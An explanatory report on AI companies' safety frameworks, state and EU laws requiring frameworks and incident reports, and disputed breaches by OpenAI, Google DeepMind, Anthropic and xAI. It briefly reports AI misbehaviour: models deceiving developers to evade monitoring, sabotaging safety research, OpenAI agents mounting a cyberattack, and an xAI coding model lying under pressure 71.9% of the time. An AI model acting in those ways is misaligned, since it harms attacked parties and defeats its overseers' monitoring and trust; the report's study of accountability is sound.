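# Should AI companies publicly report on whether they follow their own safety frameworks?

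## What would a company report, and who is asking for it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards each level of risk requires. The main risks are that a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or escape its developers' control. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, G42, Cohere, Naver and Magic. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy.

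California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, as METR notes. People disagree about whether companies should also report, regularly and in public, on how closely they followed their frameworks. Several watchdog groups want outsiders to be able to check this. Companies have tended to prefer narrower disclosure, often only to regulators.

### How a framework works

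A framework ties together a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is unusually precise. It requires a jump as large as the one between its models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Most companies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies typically refer to "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in what an attacker could do) without specifying how much is meaningful.

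The company tests a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. Both timing and effort matter, because a low-effort test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Naver promises to retest every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, while seven of the twelve companies don't commit to a regular schedule.

If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, from theft. Others make misuse harder, for example by monitoring users or restricting access to people the company has vetted. The company then decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

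All of this gives an outsider fairly concrete things to check: the date of a test, its result, the safeguards in place on release day, and who gave approval.

### One late test, on paper

Suppose a company promises in its framework to "test every model for bioweapons help before release". It releases a model on 1 March, but the tests don't finish until 15 March. The release harms nobody, and the tests show that the model helps a would-be attacker no more than a search engine does.

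In a *compliance report*, the company states, with evidence, whether it met each commitment in its framework. It would list this commitment as "not met" and give the two dates, the reason for the delay and whatever it has changed since. In a *noncompliance disclosure*, the company announces that it failed to meet one of its commitments, ideally soon after someone notices. This is narrower and faster than a compliance report, and here it would cover only the late test.

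A *capability report* states what a model can do in the dangerous areas and how the company tested it. Here it would describe the questions put to the model, how hard the testers tried to draw out its knowledge, and the comparison with a search engine. Even an excellent capability report could leave readers unaware of the lapse, unless they compared the test dates with the release date. Companies already write such reports for internal use. Stelling and colleagues describe a Capabilities Report that goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and similar reports that go to Anthropic's chief executive. So at least those two companies already have much of the raw material for a compliance report.

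A company publishes a *system card*, or model card, with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. On 1 March this card would lack the bioweapons results, which a revised card would add two weeks later. Someone who knew the framework well could work out that the company had broken a promise, but other readers would just see a complete card.

An *incident report* tells an authority or other companies about an event that caused harm or nearly did. The late test probably wouldn't lead to one. Frontier Model Forum (2026), the large developers' industry body, argues that not every near-miss or anomaly should require a formal report and that voluntary channels are better for the less serious ones. A missed deadline without consequences falls even further short of warranting a formal report, so even a strict incident-reporting regime would miss many broken commitments.

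Compliance also differs from safety. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues for public reports on the risk itself, with redactions limited to key intellectual property and very dangerous details. In the invented case, the company might correctly conclude in a risk report that the two weeks added almost no danger, and also correctly record a failure in its compliance report. A company may also follow a weak framework fully while its models become dangerous, which is more worrying.

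### Who would read it

The public cannot make a company publish more than it chooses to, but some members of the public have skills the company may lack. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes this argument for capability reports in particular. It argues that outside experts can find flaws in a test that even a well-meaning company has overlooked, and that biosecurity specialists need warning before a dangerous ability spreads.

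A regulator can ask for the missing pages, consult specialists in national security or public health, or arrange further tests. But if companies report only to the regulator, it publishes either summaries of what it receives or nothing, and everyone else has to trust it to act.

A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether the company did what its framework commits it to, falls somewhere between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts read confidential material and publish their conclusions, so the public would see the verdict but not the evidence behind it. A few companies have promised something like this. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That reviewer would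 catch the late test in the invented case but would have no reason to check whether the test was any good.

A company's own employees are the most likely to know when its report is false. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a think tank on AI policy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". A compliance report that a company writes about itself therefore depends heavily on employees having a safe way to report breaches. Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. Most companies' frameworks contain no comparable promise.

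### Who is asking

Some of the most specific requests come from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who set up the website AI Lab Watch to score companies on safety. In the site's October 2024 list, *What AI companies should do*, he asked companies to test regularly against thresholds fixed in advance and to "publish evals and thresholds, or have an auditor comment" ("evals" are tests of a model's abilities). He also asked them to publish updates or open themselves to an auditor, and perhaps to give staff a way to flag false statements. By the time AI could triple the pace of AI research, he wanted companies to be showing their risk assessments and release plans to outside auditors, who would then publish a summary of how well the company was doing, the main problems and an overall estimate of the risk.

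These requests are weaker than a demand for a public compliance report, because Stein-Perlman treated an auditor as an acceptable substitute for publication. He was also unsure how much they would achieve, and conceded in a footnote that this kind of accountability might do little good if only one company adopted it.

His reasons had more to do with incentives than with catching cheats. In a post on AI Lab Watch, he argued that a company that finds a good safety measure should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is carrying it out. Doing so makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit and encourages competitors to copy the measure.

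In the spring of 2024, Stein-Perlman also sent questions to several of the largest developers. He asked Anthropic exactly when its policy triggered new tests, and whether it still felt bound by earlier promises about releasing models. He asked Google DeepMind what its various safety councils had the power to do, and Meta whether any level of risk would stop it from releasing a model's weights. A week later he had one reply, from a person writing in a private capacity who answered none of the questions. He had been unable to reach Microsoft. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later sent corrections, including two facts that were not yet public, and Anthropic's score on the site rose from 45 to 48. No other company sent anything substantive. A week is short, and Stein-Perlman said that he had not tried hard and did not mean to shame anyone, so the silence is poor evidence of secrecy, though it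 does show how much an outside scorekeeper depends on companies' goodwill.

He ran into another problem when he began to list companies' lapses of integrity. In the discussion of AI Lab Watch's *New page*, he explained that OpenAI and Anthropic had more entries than others partly because they talked and promised more, whereas he knew of hardly any for xAI. Compliance reports would have the same bias, because a company that makes more commitments has more possible breaches to report.

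In May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. The site seems to have since become inactive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) dates its last update to 15 September 2025.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, first rated AI companies in 2024, using everything they had published, and updated its ratings in July 2026. Its December 2025 evaluation covered only the companies' safety frameworks. Six SaferAI researchers (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Bruno Galizzi, Max Schaffelder, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos) scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked down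 phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment for every criterion would score 54%.

Two caveats apply to the ranking. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

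Several of the criteria concern transparency. Anthropic scored 77% on sharing test results, OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each reached 75% on telling the public about risks. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside testers write up their findings without interference. The audit criteria cover compliance checks, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

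These scores rate companies' promises rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share test results. They also find that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company kept them. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants compliance reports, because a company that has said only what it "may" do could report full compliance whatever it did.

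The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

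| Company | Information sharing | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F | F |

(The index's running text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table has a C, which is also the grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).)

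Very little of Anthropic's B+ for information sharing can reflect openness about compliance. Eight of the ten indicators in that area reward a company for publishing something, signing something or speaking up, such as publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), describing how its models should behave, reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. A ninth covers the pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 to develop a framework, which a company can honour without following the framework. Only the indicator on serious incidents includes a track record of reporting.

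The governance grade comes a little closer. Three of its four indicators cover whistleblowing, which affects whether a breach would become known, and one of those measures how companies have treated staff who spoke up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy.

One indicator in the index covers whether independent experts check a company's safety tests, and the reviewers found that almost no company arranges this. They also noted OpenAI's statement that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Whether that would break a promise to test "before release" depends on what the company means by release, so a useful compliance report would have to define the term.

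None of the 37 indicators, as the Future of Life Institute defines them, involves checking a company's actions against each commitment in its framework. The institute could hardly have done this from outside, since it acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. So its main recommendations lean towards outside checks: an independent audit at Google DeepMind, an audit mechanism for Meta's framework, and a commitment from OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. They do not include a regular public compliance report written by the company itself.

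## What must companies report by law, and who gets to read it?

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large AI company to break its own safety framework, but does not require the company to announce violations. The law passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to publish the results of a yearly outside audit, the closest any of the three states comes to requiring a public compliance report.

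### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full statute.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these topics,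 so even a vague promise can satisfy the law.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company can therefore act under a weaker rule before anyone outside knows. In the invented case of the late bioweapons test, the company could drop its promise on 27 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the new wording in late March. The statute has no rule on which version binds the company in the meantime.

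The company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A system card can serve as this report. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework".

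That last item is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a compliance report, but it covers steps the company took and doesn't mention steps it missed. It also comes only with a release, so a company that breaks a promise two months later has no scheduled public report in which to disclose it. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must generally describe and justify what it removed.

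SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says nothing about compliance can't break this rule, but it has to say something in its transparency report. If the company in the invented case listed bioweapons testing among the steps it had taken by 1 March, it would take a legal risk. It would still have broken its framework if it left the tests out, but outsiders would have to notice the omission to find out.

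Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. Starting in January 2027, the office will give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

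The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, making a misleading statement or failing to file a report. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue.

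*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law lets companies design their own practices on trust and empowers government to verify their claims. The statute's text relies much more on trust than on verification. When companies redact something, they must keep the unredacted version for five years, but no clause provides for an official to read it routinely. In practice, the attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee, whom the law protects in some cases, or from a careful outside reader. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

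### What California took out

An earlier version of the bill would have gone much further. Under amendments its author agreed to in July 2025, an independent auditor would have checked each year from 2030 whether a large developer had complied with its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support any meaningful conclusion (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The second check would have dealt with the vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues found.

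The public would have seen only a high-level summary of the audit. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the summary to the attorney general, who would have included it in an annual public report. The committee chose 2030 because it accepted that too few qualified auditors existed, and it hoped the requirement would help create them.

The July version would also have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, on the reasoning that the most serious risks may appear well before release. A company would have had to report to the attorney general the first time a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds.

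By September, all of this had been removed from the bill. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted it amended. Anthropic supported it. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm.

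The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations to the Legislature. This could matter a lot, because the committee warned in July that more efficient training might reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

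California removed the audit that would have checked whether developers followed their frameworks, but it made the duty to follow them more explicit. The 8 July version of the bill required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. By September, the bill also required them to "comply with" those protocols.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and adhere to it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. Maximum fines fell here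 too, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's regulator has broad powers to write and enforce rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail than California's officials can. It's too early to know whether it will.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring checks on compliance itself. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. This duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must then publish a redacted version of the audit report, according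 to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

This would give the public a regular document about compliance that the company didn't write. However, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The audit assesses compliance with the Act, so it covers a promise in a framework only to the extent that the Act makes that promise binding. Both the audit duty and the framework duty begin on 1 January 2028, so the audits won't show how companies behave in 2026 or 2027.

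Even so, people outside Illinois will benefit, because anyone can read the audit reports that companies publish for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers deploy the same systems across the country.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, the think tank CSIS found that the more ambitious state bills failed and the ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The Illinois audit requirement complicates this pattern because few companies had taken on such audits voluntarily.

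The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Companies can sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each covered model, but they must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the Code, each company should also assess, at least once a year, whether it has adhered to its framework. This addresses compliance more directly than SB 53 does, but the public may never see the result. The possible fines are far larger than in the American states. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

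| Law or code | What is public | What goes to the authority | Must the company report on compliance? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Framework, changes to it, and a transparency report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, both confidential | Only a summary of steps taken, with each new model | No routine check; the attorney general can sue |
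| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework and transparency reports | Incident reports | No outside audit | Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Safety practices and redacted audit reports | Incident reports, within 72 hours or, if lives are at imminent risk, 24 hours | Yes, through an annual audit | An independent auditor; the attorney general enforces |
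| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries, in some cases | Full framework and model reports | Yearly self-assessment, with no general duty to publish it | The AI Office |

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. It is still unclear whether the auditors will check companies against their own frameworks, or whether the public will see the findings.

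### A framework for the law and another for the company

SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its framework, so it matters which document counts as that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a statutory framework, a separate document that they designate to meet their legal duties, and have kept their older voluntary frameworks.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to the company's Transparency Hub, the framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

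The two documents cover different risks. The statutory framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control by AI; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Only the voluntary policy seems to cover AI that could take over the work of Anthropic's own researchers.

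Anthropic's voluntary policy requires more reporting than SB 53 does. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover any safety goals the company failed to meet and noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described. That is much of what a regular compliance report would contain. But the company measures itself against its last report and its published goals, and doesn't have to go through every commitment in the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

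Reporting on breaches of the policy itself is more private. When staff report a breach, the company must investigate it and update its board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and "may provide public notice". So if a company ran a test for bioweapons risks late but no harm resulted, the board would learn of the delay in a quarterly update, provided someone reported it, and the public might never learn of it.

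Anthropic has kept its roughly annual outside review of procedure but doesn't promise to publish the result. Its policy also provides for a different kind of review, in which outside experts comment on a Risk Report and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. The policy requires this only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. A review requested by the Trust can be private.

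OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. The document's stated aim is to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's statutory framework is vaguer than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in at least one place. The Preparedness Framework has a precise threshold for AI that improves AI. The statutory framework puts self-improvement under loss of control, where the top tier describes a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects" that can work independently for long periods. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had misjudged whether a model fit that description. The statutory framework says only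 that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

OpenAI's statutory framework says the company will assess the document at least once every 12 months. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't adhered to the framework, it will "draft and implement a remediation plan" and update the framework as appropriate. It ties this commitment to the EU Code alone and makes no equivalent promise for California. It also doesn't promise to publish the finding or the plan. It does promise to publish material updates to the framework within 30 days, with reasons, so the public might see that a rule had changed without learning that OpenAI had broken it.

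Having two documents also affects what the state can punish. SB 53 penalizes a company for violating the framework it adopts under the law, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework is probably not a violation. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about its management of catastrophic risk in general. A company that broke a voluntary promise and said nothing about it would probably be within the law, but if it falsely claimed to have kept the promise, California could sue.

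## Have companies followed their frameworks, and how did outsiders find out?

Companies have missed some of their safety commitments, and they dispute several other alleged breaches. Outsiders spotted most of these cases by comparing a company's published documents with each other. Anthropic volunteered a list of its own shortfalls in 2024. OpenAI learned of the most serious event, a cyberattack by its own AI agents, when the victim reported it.

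### What companies promised in Seoul and at the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

They also promised something close to a compliance report. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits signatories to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share what they can't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The text sets no schedule or format for these disclosures, so a company could argue that its ordinary system cards are enough.

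The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, graded the signatories when the deadline passed. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. A company could publish something on time and still fall short, as xAI did with its draft.

Four more companies have since signed. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

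Outsiders have more closely examined an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

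A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have protected its weights well and said nothing about it. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a compliance report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did about each one.

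### Anthropic reports on itself

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reviewed how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic (2026) still lists the four shortfalls it found in the policy's public log:

- It finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
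- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This could have made a model look less capable than it was.
- In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the third, which the company had recorded in an internal Capability Report.

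In three of the four cases, Anthropic also changed the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and noted that it couldn't yet predict safety margins with confidence. It argued that the three-day delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. This is plausible, but the company disclosed a breach and loosened the rule on the same day. A useful compliance report would have to measure a company against the rules in force at the time.

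The log, last updated in May 2026, has no second list of this kind. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, and it also posts updates on its safety goals. In April, it announced that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

Other commitments depend on judgements that are much harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but conceded that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for more capable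 models. Outsiders can confirm that this report exists, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic was right about the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on The Midas Project's findings. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

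Later that month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, though it says it remains free to pause. Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments. A company that removes its most demanding promise could still truthfully report full compliance with its framework.

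### OpenAI and the meaning of its own rules

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

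Much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the company monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could suggest that using any High-rated cyber model internally required these safeguards, but OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

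OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that the model had shown no such long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI had admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability, so even on its own reading, its compliance depended on an ability it couldn't measure well.

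Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That argument is hard to rebut, because a company that interprets its rule on release day has a reason to prefer the lenient reading. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

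A second dispute followed in September 2026, over OpenAI's statutory framework, which sorts risks into tiers from one to three, with higher tiers for more dangerous abilities. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

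OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, which the statutory framework covers.

The wording of the statutory framework supports both sides. OpenAI says there that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory". It doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model, so the missing tiers alone may not be a breach. But it does say that it estimates the risk of loss of control and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. If OpenAI published no assessment of that risk for these models, that would be harder to explain.

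### Late reports from Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had promised the White House it would publish reports on major new models that advanced the state of the art. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with detailed test results, TIME reported. Google had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

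In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They also objected that Google hadn't said whether the UK AI Security Institute was among its outside testers. Google had already called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute.

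The lawmakers' case was weaker than it sounded. The Seoul signatories agreed to report their models' capabilities publicly, but the text set no deadline and didn't require them to name their testers. The delay still mattered, because people used the model for more than a month before they could read the detailed results.

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

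The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it. Google may have kept its promise to test and published the results a week later. A compliance report with the test dates would show whether it did.

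### xAI misses its own limit

xAI's case leaves much less room for argument. Its February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders, and the company said it would publish an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when that deadline passed, according to a TechCrunch report that 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes. The full framework came out in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

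In it, xAI said it would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below 50%. The test checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if it differs from the one the model gives when asked neutrally.

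About a week later, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because xAI didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. But the framework contained no exception for coding models.

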